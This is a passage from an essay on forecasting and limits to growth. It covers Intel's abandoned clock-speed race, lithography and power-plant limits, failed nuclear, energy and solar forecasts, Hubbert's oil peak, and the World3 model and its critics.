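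Intel could probably have made the chip. An analyst quoted by CDRinfo thought so, and hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 GHz. The limit was heat, which rose steeply with clock speed. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, so power grows roughly with the cube of the speed, and a chip that runs 10 per cent faster gives off about a third more heat. This makes the slowdown more like Tang and Riley's blended shortages than like the strict minimum of the barley table, although in the sales figures it looked like an abrupt stop.

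The same cube rule makes two slower cores attractive. *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, a set of slides by Naffziger, an engineer at the rival firm AMD, compares one core with two that run at 85 per cent of its speed and voltage. According to the slides, the pair uses about the same total power and delivers about 1.7 times the performance. The cube rule alone gives a slightly lower figure. For equal power, each core would have to slow to 79 per cent, and the pair would do about 1.6 times the work. Either way, the pair outperforms a faster single core if the software can divide its work between the two (Amdahl's law describes how much performance is lost if it can't).

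On the day Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium, The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) predicted that Intel would reach 4 GHz in 2006. Intel did not sell a desktop processor with a standard speed of 4 GHz until 2014.

### Why the warning changed so little

Gelsinger knew about the power problem when he predicted 20 to 30 GHz in the last paragraph of his 2001 address, so ignorance does not explain the failed forecast. In the same address, he cites a companion paper by Borkar and thanks him. He includes a chart of projected power, describes the figures as prohibitive for any practical use, and concludes that "business as usual" will not work. He also proposes putting several cores on one chip.

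The wording of that paragraph suggests that the reason was Intel's record of forecasting too low. Gelsinger recalls that the company's 1989 forecast had seemed bold but turned out far too low, and he presents the new one in the same spirit. Yu drew a similar lesson from the same record. A forecaster who has been too cautious twice is likely to discount the next reason for caution. In this case the lesson was misleading, because the 1989 forecast was too low largely because designers had gained extra speed from shorter stages, and that source of speed was now running out. Gelsinger attributed the 50-fold rise in frequency over the 1990s to a factor of 13 from better manufacturing and a factor of 4 from design.

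There was a better argument for optimism. Chips had run into heat limits before, and each time technology had, in Naffziger's phrase, "bailed out" the designers. The industry had moved to a cooler kind of transistor, first from bipolar to NMOS and then from NMOS to CMOS, the type that Dennard's rules describe. After two successful switches and no failures, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-four chance that the next one fails, which is a fair reason to bet on the trend. But anyone could also check whether a cooler replacement for CMOS was available. Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* had said since 1995 that no new technology seemed to be around the corner. Yu had also listed power among the areas that needed a breakthrough, and then made a forecast that assumed one.

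The roadmap's numbers were meant to tell suppliers what the industry would need from them, and Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in writing it. Lowering the target early might have led suppliers to stop working on the problem. Still, some of the targets were strange. For the fast transistors of 2016, the tables had a threshold of 3 millivolts, down from 190 in 2001, and a thousand times as much leakage. A switched-off transistor would have passed about one part in 150 of its full current, compared with one part in 90,000 in 2001. The roadmap flagged requirements with no known solution, but the clock speeds were in a separate table, and readers could quote them without the flags. The roadmap's model of clock speed did not include a cap on power until the 2007 edition, eight years after Borkar's paper.

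Intel also had a commercial reason to keep promising faster chips. It had spent years persuading customers that more gigahertz meant a better computer, and The Register describes the company as wedded to the idea. According to CDRinfo, executives had talked for years about moving away from clock speed, often just before announcing a faster chip. It is hard to say how much each of these influences mattered, but the sources do establish that a sound estimate of a limit, from inside the leading company, did not reach the company's headline forecast.

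### Clock speed stopped and transistor counts didn't

Intel's McKinley server chip had 221 million transistors in 2002, by Markoff's account. Its two-core successor had about 1.7 billion in 2006. Gelsinger's forecast of a billion transistors by 2010 therefore came true years early, but the clock speed he forecast in the same sentence was at least five times too high. People had been using "Moore's law" loosely for growth in both transistor counts and clock speeds, so one writer could accurately say it was fine and another, just as accurately, that it was dead.

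Clock speed and transistor count had grown together because both depended on shrinking transistors, but only clock speed also depended on falling voltage. When voltage began to fall more slowly, manufacturers could still put more transistors on a chip, and they used them for extra cores and memory. Progress slowed abruptly for programs that must run one step after another, but continued for work that thousands of processors can share. A forecast of total computing power would therefore have held up much better after 2004 than a forecast of clock speed.

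Besides heat, slow memory also limited the gains from smaller transistors. According to Gelsinger, processor frequencies had risen 50-fold while the time to fetch data from main memory had barely changed, so one fetch now took as long as hundreds of instructions instead of a few. In the trade press, Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) asked bluntly what use there was in hurrying to do nothing. Better cooling might have allowed a few more gigahertz, but the processor would have spent most of the extra cycles waiting for memory.

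### The limit that kept moving

The same industry had also spent years predicting a limit that did not arrive. Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon by optical lithography, projecting light through a patterned mask. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, shows that experts had been confidently predicting the technique's end since 1977. They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

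Their argument also came from physics. The finest line that a machine can print is

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and k is a constant that covers the rest of the process. In the late 1970s, experts put the shortest practical wavelength at 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), the aperture at 0.167 and k at 1. The formula then gives 1.44 microns, and they took this as the limit of the technology.

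The formula was right, but two of its three numbers, the aperture and k, were not constants. The aperture of 0.167 was the ceiling for mirror-based machines, and machines with glass lenses, which could go higher, were only just appearing. Nikon and Canon then made lenses that experts had thought impossible. A larger aperture gives a shallower depth of focus, and chipmakers had insisted on a depth three times the line width. As their factories became more precise, they learned to work with a depth about equal to the line width, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5 and lowered the limit to 0.48 microns. Better light-sensitive coatings and process control then reduced k to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. At the same wavelength and aperture, a k of 0.5 gives a limit of about 0.24 microns.

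Henderson argues that people in the industry had worked with one design for so long that they mistook its current performance for a natural limit. Experts were still making this mistake in 1994, when they put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years. The 2001 roadmap extended optical lithography to 0.065 microns, and manufacturers began using much shorter, extreme ultraviolet wavelengths in volume only around 2019.

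So physics-based warnings failed repeatedly in lithography but proved right about heat, in the same factories and often in the same decade. One difference is how far current practice was from the physical limits. Lens apertures could triple and k could halve, but leakage could improve far less. Borkar assumed that at 30 °C leakage grew tenfold for every 80 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage, and thermal physics sets a floor of about 60 millivolts for an ordinary transistor. Even a transistor at that floor would have allowed thresholds only about a quarter lower for the same leakage, which is less than two generations of progress at 15 per cent a generation. The industry changed Borkar's other figures, such as chip size and clock speed, which were design choices.

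## What did energy forecasters miss, and which limits never arrived?

American electric utilities had a steadier and much longer trend than the chip industry. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, report that electricity use grew by 12 per cent a year from 1900 to 1920 and then by about 7 per cent a year until 1973, doubling every ten years. The price households paid for a kilowatt-hour fell from about 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 money.

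Most of this came from better power stations. A steam plant burns fuel to boil water and uses the steam to spin a turbine. Hotter steam at higher pressure turns a larger share of the fuel's energy into electricity. This share, called thermal efficiency, rose from 2.5 per cent at Thomas Edison's 1882 station to 22 per cent for American plants by 1947.

Bigger machines also cut costs. Engineers estimate that 1 per cent more capacity adds about 0.6 per cent to the price of the equipment, so a unit twice the size costs about 50 per cent more, and each megawatt costs about a quarter less. A Chicago utility installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929. American utilities were buying 1,000-megawatt units in 1965 and 1,300-megawatt units in 1972.

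### The power stations stopped improving before the trend did

Power plant efficiency stalled first, levelling off at about 33 per cent in the late 1950s (Gordon 1992, *Forward into the Past*). The theoretical limit was about 48 per cent and a few plants reached 40, but higher efficiency required exotic, expensive steels. Typical units of the 1960s ran about 100 degrees hotter than those of the 1950s, and corrosion increased fiftyfold. The most efficient plants broke down so often that managers stopped ordering them.

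Utilities could still cut costs by building larger units, and costs kept falling for another decade, much as shorter pipeline stages had kept clock speeds climbing. Then the gains from size ended too. Units above 600 megawatts were out of service up to five times as much as units of around 100 megawatts. Heavier machines take longer to cool down for repairs and to heat up again, and in the largest turbines, spinning could put 33 tons of force on a blade weighing 7 pounds.

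Hirsh (2013), in *Fifteen years later*, calls this "technological stasis" and blames the behaviour of executives, engineers and manufacturers as well as the hardware. Before the Second World War, manufacturers built a larger unit, ran it, fixed its faults and only then designed the next. After the war, demand grew so fast that utilities pressed for the next size before anyone had experience with the last. At a 1955 engineering conference, one participant warned that "size has now outrun progress" in metallurgy. Manufacturers later developed very high-pressure "supercritical" boilers, which made up 63 per cent of new installations in 1970–74. After years of unexpected maintenance, their share fell to 6 per cent in 1981–82.

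So the growth in demand distracted people from the limit and also eliminated the trial period in which they would have met it on a small scale. The industry's averages hid the problem too, as Gordon's data on American fossil-fuel plants show.

| Period | Output per employee, new plants (million kWh) | Output per employee, all plants (million kWh) | Share of capacity used, new plants | Share of capacity used, all plants |
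|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–65 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 61% | 53% |
| 1966–68 | 39.2 | 23.5 | 59% | 57% |
| 1969–71 | 33.9 | 26.0 | 48% | 57% |
| 1972–74 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 44% | 53% |
| 1975–77 | 30.4 | 27.2 | 42% | 47% |

New plants performed best in 1966–68 and declined after that. The average for all plants kept rising until 1972–74 because even disappointing new plants did better than the old ones. Utilities opened only six to eleven of these plants a year, so the figures are noisy, and clean-air rules added staff during the 1970s. Still, an analyst who compared the newest plants with the rest could have seen the decline several years before it showed up in the average.

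Prices were another sign that efficiency gains were stalling. After inflation, electricity prices fell 6.7 per cent a year from 1923 to 1948, but only 1.3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1963 and 0.8 per cent a year from then until 1973. Cheap fuel made the stall easy to tolerate. When the 1973 oil embargo raised fuel costs, utilities had no efficiency gains left to offset them, so they raised prices and customers cut back. Consumption fell in 1974 and again in 1982, and growth from 1973 to 2012 averaged about 2 per cent a year. According to the synopsis at Blackwell's of Hirsh's earlier book on the industry, most managers did not recognise how severe the technical problems were, or did not want to believe it, and worked on finance and public relations instead.

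### The reactors that nobody built

Forecasts of nuclear power were based on that 7 per cent trend. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, by Gielecki and Hewlett, reports that in 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the industry, forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt, so this meant roughly a thousand reactors. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 98 gigawatts.

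Forecasts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, were just as far off. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gave the IAEA's reference case for world nuclear capacity in 2000 as 3,600 gigawatts and its maximum as 5,300. Actual capacity that year was about 350 gigawatts, and Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* puts it at only 377 at the end of 2024.

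Goodman and Krymm also collected the forecasts that Americans had made for 1980, a much nearer date.

| Year of forecast | US nuclear capacity forecast for 1980 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1966 | 95 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1970 | 150 |
| 1972 | 132 |
| 1974 | 102 |

Utilities had about 52 gigawatts of nuclear capacity running in 1980, so the oldest forecast was the closest. The later forecasts tracked orders for new plants. In the first nine and a half months of 1967, according to the magazine Resources, utilities announced 30 new nuclear plants totaling about 25 gigawatts. But an order showed only that a utility expected a plant to be cheap, and utilities were ordering large reactors before they had much experience with smaller ones.

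Construction cost was the first limit to appear. Gielecki and Hewlett compare what utilities expected to pay when they began building with what they eventually paid, excluding interest.

| Construction began | First estimate (1982 dollars per kilowatt) | Final cost (1982 dollars per kilowatt) | Final cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
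| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities learned to raise their estimates, but costs rose faster. Even when a plant was 90 per cent complete, its estimated cost was about 14 per cent too low on average. Larger plants should have been cheaper per kilowatt, but they took so much longer to build that the delays cancelled the saving. Most American reactors were also custom-built, and by the time a builder learned something from one plant, it had usually started the next.

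Growth in electricity use then slowed from 8.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 to 2.9 per cent a year between 1973 and 1993, by Gielecki and Hewlett's figures. Utilities placed their last reactor order of that period in 1978, and cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a 1970s study, already described the industry's history as "rags-to-riches-to-rags".

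Regulation had been adding to costs all along, but it tightened most sharply after a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Orders for new plants had stopped by 1979. The new rules made existing plants and those under construction much more expensive. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990.

The middle of the AEC's 1972 range was about 12 times too high. A rough calculation suggests that slower growth in electricity demand accounts for a factor of a little over 3, and that the remaining factor of nearly 4 arose because nuclear power won a smaller share of the market than forecast. Had electricity use kept growing at 7 per cent a year, it would have been 6.2 times as large in 2000 as in 1973. At the 2.4 per cent that Hirsh and Sovacool give for the thirty years after 1973, it was 1.9 times as large, less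 than a third of what the earlier trend would have produced.

Goodman and Krymm did list financing, licensing and public attitudes as constraints, but admitted that nobody could yet put numbers on several of them. They had numbers for uranium and gave it several pages. In their reference case, the industry would almost exhaust the known reserves of cheap ore by 1990. That shortage never arrived, because utilities never built the reactors that would have used the ore. It would probably have been a soft limit anyway, since they estimated that a fivefold rise in the price of uranium would make nuclear electricity at most 50 per cent more expensive. They thought the harder constraints were technical and engineering problems, of a kind that people had shown they could solve over the previous twenty years.

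By 1980 the IAEA had cut its forecast for 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 gigawatts. Each low estimate it made between 1980 and 1987 was below the one before (IAEA, 1989). Recent revisions have been upward. According to World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, the IAEA raised its low projection for 2050 by 14 per cent in its 2026 edition.

### Errors of two and errors of ten

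Forecasts of total energy use were also too high, though by much less. In *What Can History Teach Us*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared long-range American forecasts with actual use in 2000, when the country consumed 103 exajoules of primary energy (energy counted before conversion into electricity or motor fuel). Dupree and West made the last official forecast before the 1973 embargo by extending the previous growth rate of about 3.6 per cent a year. The economists Hudson and Jorgenson based their 1979 forecast on a statistical model of the economy. The table also includes two nuclear forecasts and a forecast of renewable energy by the physicist Amory Lovins that Smil (2006) examined in *Energy at the Crossroads*.

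| Forecast for 2000 | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US energy use, Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.4 |
| US energy use, Dupree and West, before the embargo | 201 EJ | 103 EJ | 2.0 |
| US energy use, Dupree, 1975 | 172 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.7 |
| US energy use, Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.6 |
| US new renewables, Lovins, 1976 | about 32 EJ | 3.2 EJ | 10 |
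| US nuclear capacity, AEC, 1972 | 825–1,500 GW | 98 GW | 8–15 |
| World nuclear capacity, IAEA, 1974 | 3,600 GW | about 350 GW | 10 |

Forecasts of total energy use were wrong by a factor of up to two, and forecasts of a single source by a factor of about ten. Much of the difference is probably because customers can switch between sources more easily than they can do without energy. A kilowatt-hour from a reactor is worth the same to them as one from a coal plant, so a fairly small difference in cost can decide which source gets nearly all the orders.

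The forecasters also had some luck. The 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, was almost exactly right about 1980, but only because its growth rate was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s. Lovins forecast nearly the right total for 2000, but his curve was falling at that point while actual use was rising.

Hudson and Jorgenson's error is harder to excuse than the others, because they assumed roughly the right energy prices but missed how much less energy Americans would need for the same output. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out that the models of the early 1970s extended trends from years when cheap oil had made efficiency unnecessary. The potential to save energy went unused in those years, so forecasters could not tell from the record how large it was, and the bottleneck hid a benefit from them.

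Two groups did find what forecasters missed. In the summer of 1973 the American Physical Society brought physicists together to compare the energy that machines and buildings used with the minimum that thermodynamics allows, and they found a very large gap. In California, nearly all households in the Sacramento valley had an air conditioner by the late 1970s. The California Energy Commission reasoned that demand from air conditioning could not keep growing as it had, and correctly forecast slower growth in electricity use. This reasoning could have failed if people had built much bigger houses or kept them cooler.

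Unlike the Californians, Chauncey Starr, an influential energy analyst of the 1960s, made the mistake of extending a trend without considering in his article where it might end. The share of American energy going into power stations had grown by 2.6 per cent a year for decades, and Starr projected that it would reach 50 per cent in 2000. But this was catch-up growth, and a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it had to slow eventually. The actual share in 2000 was 33 per cent.

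### The oil peak that held for decades

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when oil production in the United States would peak. He avoided the main weakness of S-curve forecasts by taking the ceiling from estimates of all the oil the country would ever produce, rather than from the production record. He then drew production as a bell-shaped curve whose area equaled that total. The peak would come in about 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years, for the same reason that a larger starting surplus of input B barely delayed the kink in the earlier example.

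U.S. oil production reached a record of about 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Drillers then combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to get oil out of shale. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The country has now produced well over 200 billion barrels in total.

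Hubbert's ceiling was an estimate of what companies could recover with the methods and prices they knew. Geologists had long known that shale held oil, and companies had been fracturing wells since the 1940s, but high oil prices after 2005 gave companies a reason to work out how to fracture shale cheaply. Forecasts of a world oil peak have done worse than Hubbert's. According to the journal Futuribles, the predicted date has shifted wildly. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) found a similar fault in its own natural gas forecasts. Estimates of the resource rose steadily, and technology improved faster than the forecasters had assumed.

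The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same kind of argument about British coal in 1865. Geologists had measured the coal, so Jevons reasoned that England could either burn it quickly and decline, or burn it slowly and never flourish. Craig and colleagues note that oil and other new technologies overturned that conclusion.

### Solar power and the limit behind cheap panels

Official forecasters kept expecting a limit on solar power growth that did not come. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency forecast 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that in 2016. Later editions of the forecast started from the new, higher level but again assumed that yearly installations would stay roughly flat. The US Energy Information Administration's forecasts were no better, according to Visual Capitalist's *energy experts are hilariously bad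 at forecasting solar installations*. Its forecasts from 1994 to 2011 included no solar boom, and its most accurate one dated from 1979.

Subsidised purchases of solar panels made later panels cheaper. The price has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled, so each year's purchases reduced the subsidy that later buyers needed. A forecast of flat installations would make sense if subsidies were the bottleneck and governments were about to stop paying, but it leaves out this effect.

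Smil, one of the sceptics, pointed out in 2006 that the price of silicon for solar panels had recently more than doubled, and wrote that "there is no Moore's law for energy systems". The shortage was real, but manufacturers needed only a few years to build new silicon plants, and the price fell by more than 90% between 2008 and 2012. In 2024 the world installed about 600 gigawatts of solar panels, roughly 25 times the total capacity in 2009.

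Cheap solar panels have exposed another limit, the grid's capacity to take their output. Suppose a region needs 30 gigawatts at noon on a mild spring day and has 8 gigawatts of plants that cannot easily shut down. The first 22 gigawatts of solar power save fuel. Additional panels, however cheap, save none at noon unless someone can store their power or send it elsewhere. Without those options, the operator has to switch some panels off, which the industry calls curtailment.

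California's grid operator curtailed about 3.4 million megawatt-hours of wind and solar power in 2024, nearly a third more than the year before, although the state's battery capacity had grown from less than 1 gigawatt in 2019 to more than 13. More than nine-tenths of the curtailed power was solar. Solar projects also have to wait for a grid connection. American power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically requested a connection about five years earlier, compared with less than two years for those that began in 2008. At the end of 2024, developers had requests pending for about 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage, nearly twice the capacity of all the country's power plants. Developers withdraw most requests, so the total greatly overstates what they will build. New data centres for AI need grid connections too.

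California's grid operator saw this limit coming. In 2013 it published a chart, soon nicknamed the "duck curve", that showed how solar power would sharply reduce midday demand for other power plants by 2020. Solar panels were still scarce, but the operator knew hourly demand and the hours of sunshine, so it could calculate the effect of adding more.

### Why some limits gave way

Most of these limits applied to one way of doing something. Hirsh and Sovacool report that the steam plant's efficiency stayed near 33 per cent, but factories that also used a plant's leftover heat got 50 per cent or more of the energy out of the fuel. A 1978 law had encouraged producers other than the utilities to build such plants, some a tenth the size of a utility's largest units. The utilities' engineers had spent decades trying to make those large units even larger.

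How quickly producers learn seems to matter a great deal. A solar manufacturer sells millions of identical panels a year and can correct a fault in the next batch. A reactor builder in 1970 waited most of a decade to learn how a design performed. Prices also matter. High oil prices funded the experiments with shale, and high silicon prices funded silicon plants. But when reactors became expensive, demand for electricity was slowing, so utilities could stop ordering them.

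These explanations come from a handful of cases with known outcomes, and they are easier to apply in hindsight. In 1967, nuclear power also had working prototypes and eager customers. But a forecaster could have seen then that utilities were ordering reactors much larger than any that had run for long. The same was true of steam plants in those years.

A forecaster who correctly predicts that people will overcome a limit may still not know when. Silicon was scarce for a few years, but American oil production took 48 years to exceed its 1970 peak. For anyone planning ten or twenty years ahead during most of that time, Hubbert's limit was effectively permanent.

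## What happens in the world models when one limit is removed?

Most of the forecasters in the energy cases studied one limit at a time. Around 1970, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put several limits into one computer model, so that they could relax one and see which of the others stopped growth. They did this work for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about 70 scientists, industrialists and officials. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results.

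### How World3 works

The group built its model, World3, using system dynamics, a method that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had developed. A system dynamics model consists of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath, and a flow is a rate that adds to it or drains it. The flows depend on the stocks, which creates feedback. A larger population has more births, which make it grow faster, but also more deaths, which slow its growth. Some effects are delayed. A newborn, for example, takes about 15 years to become a possible parent.

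World3 has five main variables: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links connect them. For example, factories use up resources and release pollution as they produce goods, including more factories. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives.

The model is extremely simplified. It treats all metals and fuels as one resource, all long-lived pollution as one pollutant, and the whole world as one country. Meadows and colleagues defended this by saying they wanted only the general shape of the future, such as levelling off, oscillation or collapse. They stressed that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction".

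The modelers had data for some links, such as the one between income and steel use, but almost none for the effect of pollution on length of life. They guessed that pollution at ten times the 1970 level would barely shorten lives, and that a hundred times the 1970 level would shorten them a great deal. Guesses like this one strongly affect the results, because pollution ends growth in several of the runs.

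### Growth runs into one limit after another

In the "standard run", Meadows and colleagues assumed that the relationships of 1900 to 1970 would continue. The simulated world still has 95 per cent of its resources in 1970, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. But use grows, and the remaining ore becomes harder to extract. In the group's 1974 equations, extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital while at least 60 per cent of the original resources remain. That share rises to 10 per cent when half remain, 20 per cent when two-fifths remain and 50 per cent when three-tenths remain. Eventually the rest of the capital cannot produce enough to replace worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, and so do farming and health care, which depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls.

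The group then relaxed the limits in turn. In the runs below, recycling and pollution controls cut new resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, and higher yields double the harvest from each hectare. All three begin in 1975, as does "perfect" birth control, under which parents have only the children they want.

| Resources | Recycling | Pollution controls | Higher yields | Birth control | What ends growth |
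|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | No | No | Costly resources |
| Doubled | No | No | No | No | Pollution |
| Doubled | Yes | No | No | No | Pollution |
| Doubled | Yes | Yes | No | No | Shortage of farmland |
| Doubled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Pollution |
| Doubled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| Doubled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution together |

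Growth ends before 2100 in every case. Pollution returns in the fifth run because better harvests let industry quadruple its output, which cancels the fourfold cut in pollution per unit.

Meadows and colleagues concluded that whenever technology lifts one restraint, "the system simply grows to another limit". *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel by Meadows, Meadows and Randers, described World3 as containing "layers of changing, interlinked environmental limits". These limits are hidden, like the phosphorus in the barley example, but relaxing one in World3 brings the others closer, because more resources lead to more factories and so to more pollution.

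As with Hubbert's oil, a larger stock buys little extra time. If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, the stock lasts

ln(r × s + 1) / r years

At a constant rate of use, the chromium reserves known in 1970 would have lasted 420 years. With use growing at the actual rate of 2.6 per cent a year, they would have lasted 95 years, and five times the reserves would have lasted only 154. The 250-year supply of resources in the standard run would last about 60 years if use grew by 4 per cent a year, and twice that supply would last about 76.

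### How delay turns a limit into overshoot

Unlike the yield in the barley table, which can never exceed what the phosphorus allows, the economy in World3 can run for decades above the level the planet can sustain. It can do this because it can draw on stocks that took much longer to build up, as the crops at Rothamsted drew on old phosphate. It can also release pollution whose effects appear later.

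How far a quantity overshoots a limit depends on how fast it is growing and how late people respond. If it grows at a rate g and people react d years after it passes the limit, it will have reached e^(g × d) times the limit by then. With a delay of 20 years, a quantity growing at 1 per cent a year overshoots by about 22 per cent. At 4 per cent a year it reaches 2.2 times the limit, and at 7 per cent about 4 times. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

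Some of the delays are physical. A molecule of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a gas once common in refrigerators and spray cans, begins damaging the ozone layer 10 to 15 years after its release. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children on average, because it has so many young people. Other delays are political, since governments have to agree that there is a problem before they act.

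The result of overshoot depends on whether overuse damages the limit itself. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004) mentions that New England several times built more sawmills than its forests could supply. The mills closed, the forest grew back over some decades, and people built too many mills again. But if cattle eat grass down to the roots, the soil can blow away, and the land will then feed fewer cattle than before. World3 contains several feedback loops like the one with cattle, and they turn overshoot into collapse.

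### Did the book predict that resources would run out by 2000?

The book did not forecast exhaustion or collapse by 2000, although many people believe it did. Its main conclusion was that, if trends continued, growth would end "sometime within the next one hundred years", or by about 2072. In the 2004 version of the standard run, the world still has more than 70 per cent of its resources in 2000.

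The belief probably comes from a table in *The Limits to Growth* that listed how long known reserves would last if use kept growing. Gold would last 9 years, mercury and silver 13, tin 15, zinc 18 and oil 20. The next column assumed five times the reserves and gave far longer lifetimes, such as 50 years for zinc and oil. *The Limits to Growth* also warned that real availability depended on prices, technology and substitutes. Hecox, in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, reports that early press coverage concentrated on the book's dire predictions of collapse.

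The critics were right about the reserves. Miners have extracted more than three times the zinc reserves known in 1970, and reserves are larger today than they were then. Companies look for ore only as far ahead as is profitable, so known reserves are a poor measure of how much is in the ground.

The book's one alarming statement about 2000 was that there would be "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same, but both changed. It also projected about 7 billion people by then, and there were about 6.1 billion.

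### The economists' objection: no data and no prices

Bardi, in a history of the debate, treats the economist William Nordhaus as one of the main critics. Nordhaus's 1973 paper, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", reviewed Forrester's book about World3's smaller predecessor, but Nordhaus thought its objections applied to both models. He argued that none of the relationships in Forrester's model came from data, and that some contradicted what was known. For example, population in the model grew faster as people became richer, other things being equal, whereas in reality it grows more slowly in rich countries. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested one link in isolation, although food supply and crowding also affected population growth in the model.

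The complaint about data is less justified for World3, which was backed by plots of birth rates against income for dozens of countries, but it still applies to the model's treatment of pollution.

Nordhaus also objected that the model had no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price goes up, so buyers use less of it or switch to something else, and producers look for more. In World3, scarcity makes extraction require more capital, but it doesn't lead anyone to design products that need less metal. Meadows and colleagues had included prices in a separate study of chromium. In that study, rising prices and substitution extended the supply from 95 years to 125, by which time other materials had replaced chromium in 60 per cent of its original uses. Doubling the reserves added another 20 years.

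So prices can solve the shortage of one metal if substitutes are plentiful. For the whole economy, the dispute is about how easily capital and labour can replace land and resources (the elasticity of substitution). Nordhaus (1992) modelled this substitution as fairly easy and estimated that finite land and resources would slow growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. With easy substitution, a limit slows growth slightly but doesn't cause a collapse. World3 is much closer to the strict minimum, in which no amount of capital makes up for missing food.

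### The Sussex objection: technology improves every year

*Models of Doom* (Cole, 1973) collects replies from researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit. Their most damaging argument was that Meadows and colleagues had allowed large improvements in technology, but most of them happened once, in 1975, while population and industry went on growing exponentially. When the Sussex group let technology improve steadily instead, gains of only a percent or two a year in finding and recycling resources and in controlling pollution postponed or removed the collapse.

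A small calculation shows why the form of the assumption matters. Suppose output grows by 5 per cent a year and pollution becomes dangerous at ten times today's level.

| Change in pollution per unit of output | Years until pollution becomes dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| One cut to a quarter | 74 |
| Falls 2 per cent a year | 77 |
| Falls 4 per cent a year | 230 |
| Falls 5 per cent a year or more | Never |

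The single large cut gains 28 years, and steady progress of 2 per cent gains slightly more. If technology can keep up with growth, the limit never binds, but progress that is slower than growth only postpones it unless growth slows down.

Meadows and her co-authors answered that real technologies solve particular problems, cost money and take a long time to develop, and that the signals that prompt people to develop them are noisy and late. A society that keeps postponing limits may also face several at once and run out of capacity to deal with them, and they called time "the ultimate limit". Resilience's *Re-reading The Limits to Growth* (2012) collects these replies from the 2004 update. The team's later runs include these costs and delays. *A Synopsis*, by Meadows, Randers and Meadows, describes a run with pollution control, better yields and protection against soil erosion, in which the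 cost of the technologies and of scarcer resources causes an abrupt decline after 2070. When industry also uses resources more efficiently, the abrupt decline disappears. Industrial output starts to fall gradually from about 2040, and at the end of the century people are about as well off as they were in 2000.

That run partly supports the Sussex group, because enough technology prevents the collapse even in the authors' own model. How fast technology improves and how much it costs remain in dispute, and no one can settle either question with the model alone.

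### Are successive limits a finding or an assumption?

When one limit is removed, growth runs into another, largely because the models assume it will. Meadows and colleagues gave the simulated world finite resources, finite land, a finite capacity to absorb pollution, and people who always want more output. *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, the title of a 1974 article by Julien and Freeman, sums up the complaint that this result was built in. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. American Scientist adds that a much simpler model would have been enough if the purpose was only to show that exponential growth cannot last forever.

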